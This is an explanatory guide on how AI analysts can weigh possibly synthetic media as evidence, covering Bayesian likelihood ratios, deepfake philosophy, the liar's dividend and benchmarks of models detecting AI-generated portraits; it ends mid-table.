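# How AI analysts should weigh images, audio and video that may be synthetic

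## What is an AI analyst asked to judge when it is shown a photo or recording?

An AI analyst is a language model or multimodal model (one that takes in images, audio or video as well as text) that judges evidence for an investigation, news story or fact-check. Its users include journalists, professional fact-checkers, members of the public, and open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material such as social media posts and satellite pictures. Some of the media they show it is synthetic, meaning that AI generated or materially altered the images, audio or video.

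The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, as summarised by Factcheck.bg (2026), found that 10% of people used AI chatbots to follow the news in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. That figure covers news in general and doesn't measure how many people use chatbots to check photos. But some people clearly do, and they pass the answers on to others as evidence.

### Three common set-ups

In the simplest set-up, a user uploads a picture to a chatbot, or tags the bot under a post, and asks "is this real?" The model answers from what it can see and what it learned in training, perhaps with a quick web search. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied Community Notes, the system on X through which volunteers attach corrections to posts they consider misleading. Some of the notes linked to replies from Grok, the chatbot built into X, or to shared ChatGPT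 conversations, to support the claim that an image was synthetic. When the researchers tested such models themselves, they gave them only one image, without the accompanying post, and a choice of two labels, AI or real.

A retrieval pipeline gathers web evidence about a claim in a fixed series of steps. Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, modelled theirs on the routine of professional fact-checkers. A model first rewrites the post as a self-contained claim. As context, it then collects names, any text inside the image, a description of the picture, and the who, what, where, when and why. It uses all this to write search queries. The system sends the queries to Google Search and the picture to Google Lens, a reverse image search that finds other pages with the same or a similar image. A second model copies out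 the relevant passages, and a small trained classifier compares them with the post and the picture and returns a verdict.

In one of the researchers' examples, a post claimed that a photo showed a "Muslim congresswoman" training at an Al Qaeda camp. The retrieved passages showed that the woman was born in 1982 and the photo dates from 1978, which examining the image alone would not have revealed. But the method depends on someone having written something useful. The search found no relevant passage for 919 of the 5,704 posts, and about half of the articles it collected appeared after the post did, so a checker working on breaking news would not have had them. The researchers also left AI-generated images out of the dataset, because detecting them often takes a separate kind of forensic work.

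An agent, a model that picks its own next step and calls tools as it goes, can in principle do both jobs. It might run a detector (a classifier trained to tell synthetic from authentic media by traces in the file), look for a watermark or signed metadata, search for earlier copies of the picture, and then rerun the detector on a better copy. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how multimodal models detect fake news, describes agent-based systems that split the work into sub-tasks such as retrieving evidence and looking for contradictions. The survey adds that such systems are more complex and cost more to run. Unlike a one-shot chatbot, an agent also ends up with several signals that may disagree.

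### "Is this real?" is three questions

Whichever set-up they use, people tend to ask one short question and mean several things by it:

1. Is the file synthetic?
2. Does it show what its caption says it shows?
3. Is the underlying claim true?

A video of the US vice president, JD Vance, shows how much the answers can differ. On September 20, 2026, a post on X carried a clip in which a figure who looked like Vance and introduced himself as Vance told viewers that "things are bad", complained about petrol prices and the war in Iran, and asked for a second chance ahead of the midterm elections. *Fact Check* (2026), from the fact-checking outlet Lead Stories, traced the clip to a TikTok account that had published it a few hours earlier with the label "AI-generated". The caption on X mentioned only how many likes the video had on TikTok. Some results from two detection tools pointed to AI. The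 White House emblem on the wall also differed from the real one, and behind the figure's head hung a picture of a couch inside a heart, possibly a reference to an old false rumour about Vance's memoir.

The file is synthetic and does not show Vance speaking. But a few days earlier, a podcast had published a recording of its summit, where Vance was asked what message voters should hear before the midterms. He said, "Give us another chance or give us another couple of years". Lead Stories concluded that the synthetic file was apparently a spoof of those remarks.

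The answer to the third question depends on which claim the user has in mind. If the claim is that Vance asked voters for another chance, it is true. If it is that Vance told them things were bad, the summit remarks don't support it. Vance admitted there was "a lot of work left to do" but spent most of the answer listing achievements. A chatbot that replies only "this is fake" may leave the user believing that Vance never made the request. One that replies "yes, Vance did ask for another chance" may leave the user believing the clip is real. Each reply contains a correct statement, but the user may take it as the answer to a different question.

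The same split appears in a more serious case. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that people had shared two videos as footage of recent attacks on Riyadh airport. AI had generated one, and the other was an old video of Dubai airport. Full Fact's wording implies that the attacks did happen, but neither the synthetic video nor the authentic one showed them, so both failed the second question.

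Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report with the University of Westminster, gives a rough idea of how often AI-made media is also false. It covers 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 94 gave people a substantively false or misleading understanding, and 18 gave one that was only narrowly inaccurate. All 112 were already counted as misinformation, so the harmless share of all synthetic media is presumably bigger.

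Ai and colleagues divide the problem differently, into authenticity, consistency between the medium and its caption, and intent, meaning whether somebody crafted the content to steer beliefs. The first two match the first two questions above. Intent is useful to know, since the same file can be a joke on one account and a hoax on another, but it doesn't answer the third question. People often slant true stories, and Ai and colleagues treat signs of manipulative intent as inconclusive on their own.

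### The ways media mislead

Most people who worry about fakes picture wholly generated media. In early March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, count it among hundreds of such videos that spread on X during the conflict with Iran. People also make these videos for reasons other than politics. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checkers reports every month on false stories in Europe, found AI-generated videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of a volcano erupting in Indonesia. People probably shared them for money, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026).

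In partly edited media, someone has changed part of an authentic photo or recording, such as by swapping a face, removing a bystander or changing the words on a sign. The line between editing and generating media is blurry. Full Fact found that a video of an attack on a group carrying an anti-fascist flag was a deepfake. Someone had made it from an old image and invented the attack.

AI-enhanced media are even harder to judge. Software that sharpens or enlarges a blurred but authentic photo fills in detail that the camera never recorded. The event happened, but a face or number plate that is legible only in the enhanced copy is a guess. A detector that flags this copy is right in the sense that AI altered it, but the flag doesn't mean that the event never happened.

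Out-of-context media are authentic recordings with a false date, place or description, like the Dubai video and the 1978 photo. Making them takes no technical skill, and they can easily be combined with other kinds of misleading media. *An arms race over disinformation* (Docter-Loeb, 2026) describes posts from the previous winter claiming that radical Islamists were "invading" European Christmas markets. The videos in these posts came from peaceful demonstrations, and the photo of a market under heavy security was AI-generated. An analyst that tested only the photo, or only one of the videos, would have missed part of the deception.

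Staged media are authentic recordings of events performed for the camera. The 1967 Patterson–Gimlin film, which supposedly shows Bigfoot walking along a creek in California, may be an example. If the sceptics are right that the creature is a person in a costume, the film is misleading even though it is unaltered and its date and place may be correct. File forensics would not detect the staging.

### How common synthetic items are

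A few organisations count how many of the items fact-checkers examine are AI-made. EDMO gets its numbers from a monthly questionnaire to its member organisations, as its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told the EESC, an advisory body of the European Union. EDMO (2025) reported a then-record share of AI-made items for October 2025, and Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) relays a higher share for July 2026. Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) and ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses a worldwide sample, provide figures from outside that network. The figures from Chrysidis and colleagues cover posts on X that drew a Community Note about an image or a video.

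| Count | Period | Items | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMO | October 2025 | 1,722 European fact-checks | 12% |
| Jornal Económico, from EDMO data | July 2026 | 1,397 European fact-checks | 18% |
| EDMO | September 2026 | 1,525 European fact-checks | 15% |
| ImageWhisperer | 1–25 January 2026 | 857 fact-checked claims worldwide | 29% |
| Full Fact | October 2026 | its own fact-checks | "nearly a quarter" |
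| Chrysidis and colleagues, images | 2021 to January 2026 | 66,135 notes on X | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, videos | 2021 to January 2026 | 86,131 notes on X | 12.8% |

AI-generated content has become more common in fact-checks over the long run. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak et al., 2024) examined 135,838 fact-checks and found that such content was rare until spring 2023, when it rose sharply. The trend has been uneven since then. EDMO's share dropped in August 2026 and recovered in September, though some of the movement may reflect which organisations answered the questionnaire (30 in July, 35 in September).

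The levels are harder to compare, because the counts have different denominators. EDMO's denominator includes fact-checks of purely written claims. Dufour and colleagues found that about 80% of recent fact-checked claims involved media. If that still holds, and if all of EDMO's AI cases involved media, September's 15% becomes roughly 19% of fact-checks involving media. The figures from X have different weaknesses, because they include posts that a single volunteer considered misleading, whether or not others agreed, and the researchers sorted them with keywords and a model. When the researchers checked 600 cases by hand, they agreed with the "AI-generated" label 91% of the time for images and 87% for videos.

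All of these pools also consist of material that somebody already suspected. Ordinary photos with correct captions, for example, don't get Community Notes. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure the chance that a picture a user happens to upload is synthetic, and these sources don't provide that number.

The X data show most clearly that much of the problem has nothing to do with AI. Chrysidis and colleagues classed 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos as miscaptioned, meaning authentic media in a misleading context. A perfect detector of synthetic media would have passed all of them. An analyst that checks only whether the file itself is real will therefore miss most of the deception that people on X complain about, however accurate its checks become.

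### Four terms from probability

An analyst is rarely certain about any of the three questions, so it needs a way to express and revise partial belief.

The base rate is the share of items of a given kind that are synthetic, before anyone examines the item at hand. Among images with a Community Note, it is 16.3%. The kind of item matters a lot. Chrysidis and colleagues found AI-generated images over-represented by a factor of about 1.56 among the most viral 1% of posts, which would put the base rate for viral images with a note at very roughly a quarter.

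The prior is the probability the analyst gives a hypothesis before weighing a particular piece of evidence. A base rate is a sensible place to start, and anything else the analyst knows can shift it. If the analyst knows only that an image has a Community Note, a prior of 16% that AI made it is reasonable. If the image also came from an account whose profile reads "AI storyteller", like the one behind the Vance clip, the prior should be far higher, perhaps 90%.

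The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. When Chrysidis and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on images from 2023 to 2025, it answered "AI" for 55% of the AI-generated images and for 15% of the authentic ones (false alarms). The likelihood ratio of an "AI" answer is therefore 55/15, or about 3.7. A ratio of 1 would make the answer worthless as evidence. The odds that an image is synthetic also depend on the prior, so a ratio of 3.7 does not mean the image is 3.7 times as likely to be synthetic as authentic.

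Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. If an analyst says "70% likely to be AI-generated" about a hundred images and about 70 of them are, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are, it is overconfident. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because an analyst that said "16%" about every image with a Community Note would be almost perfectly calibrated over the whole set but no help with any single picture.

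## How far should a recording move belief when it could have been fabricated?

An analyst can rarely rule out fabrication, so it needs a way to decide what a recording is worth while that possibility stays open. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when evidence arrives, provides one. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

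odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### A worked example

Suppose a video is circulating in which a government minister hits a protester, and an analyst wants to know whether the minister did it. The evidence is only that such a video is circulating.

Suppose that if the event happened, there is a 0.3 chance that somebody filmed it and the recording got out. Suppose also that the chance that somebody fabricated a video of it is *f*, whether or not it happened.

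If the event didn't happen, only a fabricated video can be circulating, so the probability is *f*. If it did happen, there will be no video only when no real recording got out (0.7) and nobody fabricated one (1 − *f*). Treating those as independent, the probability of at least one video is 1 − 0.7 × (1 − *f*), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.7*f*. Dividing the second probability by the first gives:

likelihood ratio = (0.3 + 0.7*f*) / *f* = 0.7 + 0.3/*f*

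At *f* = 0.01 the ratio is about 31. An analyst who started at 10%, or odds of 1/9, multiplies those odds by 31 to get about 3.4, which is a probability of 77%. At *f* = 0.1 the ratio is only 3.7 and the same analyst reaches 29%, even though the video can look exactly the same in both cases.

| *f* | Likelihood ratio | From a 1% prior | From a 10% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 301 | 75% | 97% | 99.7% |
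| 0.01 | 31 | 24% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 4% | 29% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3% | 13% | 57% |

The chance of a real recording affects the ratio much less than *f* does. If that chance is 0.3 and *f* is 0.1, the ratio is 3.7. Doubling the chance to 0.6 raises the ratio to 6.4, while cutting *f* to 0.01 instead raises it to 31.

*f* is easily confused with the share of videos that are fake. If 100 of 1,000 reported events like this one happened and *f* is 0.01, there would be about 30 real videos and about 10 fabricated ones. A quarter of the videos would then be fabricated, even though *f* is only 1%. The 12.8% figure for AI involvement among videos with Community Notes is also a share of videos, so an analyst can't simply use it as *f*.

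In practice, *f* also has to account for misleading recordings made without AI. An old clip of a different minister hitting a different protester would mislead just as well as an AI fake, and so would a staged scene. If any of these could plausibly have turned up, the denominator should include them.

### What makes a fabricated video more likely

How far a recording should move belief depends most obviously on how easy it would have been to fabricate. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), published when few people could make a convincing fake, explained that people trust video partly because, unlike a sketch or a spoken claim, it used to take a lot of money and time to fake. As the price drops, more people can afford to fabricate more events, including minor ones that nobody would once have bothered to fake.

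However easy a video is to fake, somebody must also want it to exist. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, imagined a tape surfacing late in the 2020 US election campaign on which Donald Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. Rini was no fan of Trump and had reasons to suspect collusion, but would still have doubted the tape, because many political actors had strong motives to make one "regardless of its underlying truth". The worked example likewise assumes that *f* is the same whether or not the event happened. A recording of a local councillor saying something equally damaging might deserve more belief, since far fewer people would gain from forging it.

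Someone may have a motive to fabricate a recording even when nobody will believe it. In January 2018 a technologist posted a screenshot in which a Reddit user asked for a fake gay video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. The user predicted that everyone would know it was fake but that Kadyrov's reputation would be finished anyway. Nobody seems to have made the video, but the request is a reason not to assume that forgers avoid claims that are easy to debunk.

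Forgers who want to be believed tend to fabricate what their audience already expects, so *f* is often high for the same events that have a high prior. Suppose that people widely expect an event (prior 30%) and that many forgers have had the same idea (*f* = 0.3). The ratio is 1.7, and a video raises belief to 42%. For an event that nobody had thought of, with a prior of 1% and *f* at 0.001, a video raises belief to 75%. An analyst that checks a video less carefully because it "fits what we know" may be less careful with the videos that are more likely to be fake.

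This has limits, because people who fabricate for clicks like spectacle, and spectacle is often unexpected. Examples include the erupting volcano and the floods that European fact-checkers found. The analyst needs to ask whether anyone would have thought of making this particular video and had a reason to.

### What exposing a fake says about the event

In the worked example, if somebody proved that the minister's video was fabricated, it would be a mistake to conclude that the minister didn't hit anyone, though many people would.

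With *f* at 0.1, forgers produce videos of about 100 of the 1,000 reported events, 10 that happened and 90 that didn't. So 10% of the events with a proven fake happened, the same as the analyst's starting estimate. Exposing the fake therefore lowers belief from 29% back to 10%, but no further. If a search also establishes that no authentic recording is circulating, belief drops to about 7%. That further drop comes entirely from the lack of an authentic recording.

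*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Joshua Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes how, during the Spanish-American War of 1898, people staged cavalry charges for the camera and used toy boats to film naval battles. A viewer who spotted the toy boats could tell from them that the film was staged, but not whether the navies had fought.

Exposing a recording as fake sometimes counts against the event it shows, as when the forger would have had real footage if the claim were true. Suppose an army says it destroyed a bridge and releases a video of the strike, which turns out to be fabricated. Armies film their strikes, so an army that had hit the bridge would have had little need to fake the video. If the chance of a fabricated release is 0.02 when the strike happened and 0.1 when it didn't, the exposed fake has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, and a 10% prior probability of the strike falls to about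 2%.

The prior may also have come from the fake. An analyst may hold a claim at 10% only because "people are saying" it, when all of those people saw the same video. Once the video is shown to be fake, the analyst should return to the probability that was reasonable before the claim began circulating, which could be one in ten thousand.

A third is when the event would have left many authentic recordings. If the chance of one becoming public was 0.95, then finding none has a ratio of 0.05 and lowers a 10% probability to about 0.5%. Trump's campaign relied on this reasoning in 2016, when a reporter accused the campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing the reporter's arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured the alleged incident. The argument was decent at the time, but reporters later found two videos, from different angles,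 that showed Lewandowski grabbing the reporter's arm.

An exposed fake can also make the event it depicts more likely, because real events attract fakes. For example, people shared a synthetic video of attacks on Riyadh airport, and the attacks had apparently taken place. If forgers are six times as likely to fabricate footage of an attack that happened as of one that didn't, an exposed fake is mild evidence for the attack and raises a 10% prior to 40%. The factor of six is invented, but the direction seems right for breaking news, when forgers are chasing an audience already searching for pictures.

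An exposed fake should make the analyst more wary of other recordings, whatever it implies about the event. It proves that somebody is forging videos on this subject, so *f* is higher for the next video, especially if it comes from the same account.

### Is this a new problem?

Philosophers disagree about how much fakes reduce the value of recordings in general. The formula makes their disagreement easier to follow.

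Don Fallis made the most direct case for worry in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He used the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, which a reply, *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), sets out. On this account, a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more probable when that thing is true than when it is false. The greater the ratio between these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, the more information the signal carries. Deepfakes make a video of an event more probable when the event didn't happen, so videos carry less information than they used to.

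The arithmetic is right, and the worked example is an instance of it. While *f* is small, every tenfold rise in it cuts the video's ratio by nearly nine-tenths. But the argument can't establish how far *f* has risen, or for which videos. The effective value of *f* also depends on who is watching. For a viewer who can pick out half of all fakes without ever rejecting an authentic video, *f* is halved, because only the undetected fakes matter. How much smaller it gets for an AI analyst depends on the error rates of its own inspection and its tools.

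The reply compares videos with animal signals. Harmless milk snakes copy the bright stripes of venomous coral snakes, and every milk snake makes the stripes a slightly less reliable warning. The warning still works because various mechanisms limit this mimicry. According to the reply, similar mechanisms protect photography. Senders and receivers often both want an accurate picture, as with a family album. Faking a picture takes more effort than taking one with a phone. Some communities, such as photojournalism, also punish cheats.

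These are reasons to expect a low *f*, but the argument that fakes are hard to make is now much weaker. In 2022 a convincing deepfake still took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of time and a large stock of recordings of both people involved. Anyone can now get a passable clip by typing a sentence, and hundreds of AI-generated videos of the conflict with Iran spread on X in early 2026. The other two mechanisms still work, but only for some sources. A family has no reason to fake its holiday pictures, and a news photographer can lose a career over a manipulated image. An anonymous account that earns money from views doesn't share its audience's interest in accurate images and has little to lose.

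Rini's worry is different and in some ways harder to answer. Rini argues that recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony. They correct false testimony after the fact. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until he handed over a June 1972 tape of him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. Recordings also keep people honest in advance, because anyone who testifies about a public event knows it may have been taped. In 2017, Trump hinted that there might be tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired, then admitted that he had none. Many observers took the episode as support for Comey, who had had good reason to fear that tapes would surface.

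Rini fears a series of "backstop crises", in which a politician dismisses an important recording as fake and nobody can establish whether it is. After enough of these, people would treat recordings as they treat paintings, which are only as reliable as the person who made them. Recordings would then be another form of testimony, and people could no longer use them to correct other testimony.

The formula supports part of this. In 1974 hardly anybody could have faked a president's voice on tape. With *f* at 0.001, the tape's likelihood ratio is 301, enough to outweigh the testimony of several loyal aides. With *f* at 0.1, the tape is about as strong as the testimony of a moderately reliable witness. But the ratio falls gradually as *f* rises, and at no point does the tape become a different kind of evidence. Witnesses have likelihood ratios too, and the rule treats them the same way as tapes.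 It doesn't use Rini's distinction between seeing for oneself and taking someone's word for it.

The worked example treats the strength of each piece of evidence as fixed, so it misses Rini's point that the fear of being contradicted by a recording helps keep witnesses honest. Suppose a witness reports an event with probability 0.8 if it happened. If it didn't happen, the witness still reports it with probability 0.05 while afraid that a recording will turn up. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 16. If that fear goes and the rate of false reports rises to 0.2, the ratio falls to 4. So fakes that are easy to make could weaken testimony even about events for which nobody has faked a recording. Rini admits that these predictions are speculative, and eyewitness testimony has other checks, such as the speaker's reputation. But if she is right, an analyst can't make up for weaker video evidence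 just by relying more on witnesses.

People have known about doctored photographs for a century, and testimony has survived. Rini's best answer to this objection is that video was there to back photographs up. When a photo looks odd, people ask for the video, and until recently nobody could fake one overnight. The two videos of Lewandowski were convincing for that reason. A forger who can make one clip can now make a second from another angle, so a matching pair is weaker evidence than it was unless the two recordings are independent.

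Habgood-Coote thinks the story starts from a false picture of the past. In his view, people who trusted recordings were always relying on a social practice, as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it. A photograph deserved trust when the people who took, edited and published photographs followed decent norms, and often they didn't. Exhibitions showed retouched prints in the 1850s. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of "spirits", a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors posing, pasted communards' heads onto them and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's atrocities.

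Trust in news photographs grew anyway. Habgood-Coote attributes this to journalists, and later press photographers, who built a professional identity around reporting facts and turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. He concludes that deepfakes further weaken an already imperfect practice, and that changing social norms may do more good than building better detectors.

He is right that *f* was never zero, particularly once it includes old footage with new captions, and that it depends heavily on who is publishing. The same clip deserves a much bigger ratio from an agency that fires people for manipulation than from an anonymous account. But he takes too much comfort in the change being quantitative. The drop from 31 to 3.7 is large enough that a video that would have made an unlikely claim probable no longer does.

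Habgood-Coote also argues that anyone who calls deepfakes catastrophic must, given the history, distrust all recordings. That doesn't follow either, because one can give Appert's prints almost no weight and a press photo from 1975 a lot. Part of his reassurance is out of date, because it relied on the deepfakes of the time. He called most of them "superbly janky", such as a 2022 video in which President Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck. It is also unclear whether his remedy can work as fast as the problem grows. The norms he describes took decades to form, and they applied to people who could lose their jobs for breaking them.

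The value of *f* for a clip depends on the channel, the subject and the date, so an analyst shouldn't want a single value for all video, and none of these arguments provides one.

### The cost of suspecting everything

Rini thinks the greatest danger is that people learn to distrust all recordings by reflex. An AI analyst can pick up the same habit if its instructions or training warn it about deepfakes often enough. It is a mistake to conclude that a recording is no evidence because it could be fake. The video is worthless as evidence only if *f* is 1, meaning that a fabricated video was certain to appear.

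With *f* at 0.01, about 40 of the 1,000 reported events have videos in circulation, and about 31 of those 40 events happened. An analyst that dismisses every video avoids believing in about 9 events that didn't happen, but misses about 31 that did. With *f* at 0.1, a video raises the probability of an event to only 29%, so the analyst shouldn't believe the event happened on the strength of the video alone. But 29% is nearly triple the probability without the video, and easily enough to justify phoning witnesses. The reply to Fallis makes a similar point about bees, which may do well to keep visiting flowers even when most are fake, if each fake means only a short detour.

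Blanket suspicion also hurts some people more than others. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that didn't believe them. When listeners start with an unfairly low prior, only evidence with a high likelihood ratio can change their minds, and an analyst that dismisses recordings discards that evidence.

Suspicion also helps liars, because as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become, they find it easier to believe a false claim that authentic footage is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. An essay from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, explains the theory and discusses when politicians are likely to try the tactic. In the worked example, a guilty minister can reduce the public's belief from 77% to 29% by persuading them that *f* is 0.1 rather than 0.01,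 without showing that anything is wrong with the video.

False claims of fakery have already done serious damage. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video months after a stroke had taken him out of public view. Some opponents said the video was machine-generated, and some thought Bongo was dead and the military was using his image to hold on to power. He later reappeared, and Rini judges it unlikely that the video was a deepfake, but by then the accusation had contributed to a failed coup. In this case the accusers stood to gain from the doubt. More typically the person recorded does, as when Jim Fouts, an American mayor, in 2017 dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them.

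### Does crying "deepfake" work?

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two experiments, some participants watched the video and others read a transcript. In the other three, everyone read text.

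The researchers then varied the politician's response, which they had written themselves. In the main comparison, some participants saw no response, and others saw one of two versions of a false claim that the story was misinformation. The first version stressed that nobody can tell what is true these days. The second blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

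| Experiment | False claim | After text | After video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | "Nobody can tell what is true" | +0.19 | no significant change |
| February 2021 | "My opponents are behind this" | +0.15 | no significant change |
| November 2022 | "Nobody can tell what is true" | +0.24 | no significant change |
| November 2022 | "My opponents are behind this" | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Political psychologists regard an effect of 0.2 as medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the text and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either false claim. The claims worked even on supporters of the other party. They helped politicians more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a plain denial. The researchers also tested fact-checking, which can wipe out the gain.

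Against video, the tactic worked in only one of four comparisons. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss, which fits the formula. Anyone can make up a written story, so its *f* is high and a denial sounds plausible, whereas fabricated video was still unusual in 2021. Schiff and colleagues also point out that the comparison is weakened by a difference between the denials. The politician merely denied the written story but alleged that somebody had deepfaked the video, which may be harder to believe whatever the medium.

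It would be rash to assume that video has the same protection now. The one success against video came in the later experiment, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first. Chesney and Citron's theory predicts this pattern, but the later experiment also ran just after an election and recruited participants through a different platform, so greater awareness may not explain the result. Both experiments also took place before most people could generate a realistic video themselves.

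It is less clear that the false claims changed what people believed. In the last experiment, which used only text, the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. 44% of those who saw no response thought so, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that saw a false claim. Earlier experiments, with vaguer questions, found no consistent effect on belief. Some of the dividend may therefore come from giving people a reason to stay loyal, and have little to do with evidence. The claims also did not reduce trust in the media. This is mildly reassuring about Rini's crises, though one rebuttal in a survey can hardly reproduce years of public disputes.

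An analyst can treat a denial as evidence like any other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of people whose recordings are fabricated say so, and that 70% of people whose recordings are authentic falsely claim fabrication. A denial then favours fabrication by a ratio of about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. The absence of a denial is more informative, because it occurs in 30% of authentic cases and 5% of fabricated ones, a ratio of 6 in favour of authenticity.

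In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment and released an audio recording. Fukuda continued to deny the harassment, but about the recording he said only that the voice perhaps sounded like his, and that he couldn't tell because he heard his own voice through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon had to resign.

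## How well can a multimodal model tell by looking?

The simplest way for an analyst to check a suspicious picture is to look at it. How much this helps depends on how many fakes the analyst recognises and how many authentic pictures it mistakes for fakes.

### Models against people

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with people. It tested 19 models from nine providers on the same faces that 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 had judged in an earlier study. The set began with 70 real photos from a public collection. In July 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each described every photo and then generated a new portrait from that description. Four people's pictures were used as practice examples, which left 66 real and 132 synthetic portraits for the test.

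Each adult saw four labelled practice pictures and then judged 20 portraits one at a time, 10 real and 10 synthetic. Each model saw the same four pictures and judged all 198 portraits, also one at a time. It answered "real" or "AI", gave a confidence from 0 to 100 and added a one-sentence reason. The researchers scored both adults and models by balanced accuracy, which gives real and synthetic images equal weight, so an observer that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

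The adults averaged 85%, but the average fell from 88.5% for people in their 20s to 65.9% for people in their 60s. In June 2026, the best of 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 87.1%, were statistically indistinguishable from adults in their 20s and 30s. Four weeks later, the researchers tested five new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, clearly above the youngest adults. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% on the main run, but it and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged about 92% in further runs that used different practice pictures.

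Many models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.8, then among the most expensive models tested, scored 64.0%, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.7%. Kimi K3, reportedly a leader at coding, came twelfth. A model's price and general reputation are poor predictors of whether it can do this.

Some models may also have seen the answers. The real photos are public, and the whole set has been on a website since August 2025, with labels that anyone can recover from the file structure. Kim and colleagues say that such leakage would inflate the models' scores and so strengthen their main conclusion. But inflated scores would weaken the claim that models have overtaken people.

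### Sensitivity and criterion

Balanced accuracy depends on both sensitivity and the response criterion, which an analyst should keep apart. Suppose an observer gives every picture a suspicion score. Synthetic pictures score higher on average than real ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the threshold above which the observer answers "AI", measured from the midpoint between the averages. The observer answers "AI" more readily when *c* is negative and less readily when it is positive.

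Both come from the share of synthetic images the observer catches (*H*) and its share of false alarms (*F*):

d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 115 of the 132 synthetic portraits and raised one false alarm on the 66 real ones. Kim and colleagues add half an item to each count, because a perfect score would otherwise give an infinite result. That makes *H* 0.868 and *F* 0.022, with z values of 1.12 and −2.01. So d' is 3.13 and *c* is +0.44.

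Adults in their 20s had a d' of 2.33, and those in their 60s had a d' of 0.87. Their criterion stayed near zero at every age, so older people were worse at telling AI pictures from real ones but weren't biased toward either answer. The models' criteria ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 87% of the pictures AI, to +1.45 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which called nearly all of them real.

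Claude Fable 5 had the highest d' in the test, at 3.41, but with a criterion (*c*) of −0.97 it labeled 15 of the 66 real photos as AI. Its balanced accuracy on the main run was therefore no better than that of a typical person in their twenties. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, it would have caught about 96% of the fakes with about 4% false alarms, assuming the bell curves fit the data.

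### What each verdict is worth

An analyst that has only a model's verdict needs the likelihood ratio of that verdict. For an "AI" verdict, this is again the share of synthetic images the model catches divided by the share of authentic images it wrongly labels "AI". For a "real" verdict, the inverse ratio is easier to use, and it shows how many times more often the model labels authentic images "real" than synthetic ones. The last two columns below give these ratios, calculated from the counts and rates that Kim and colleagues report.

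| Observer | Fakes caught | False alarms | "AI" favours synthetic by | "Real" favours authentic by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 84.7% | 14.3% | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 58 | 7.6 |
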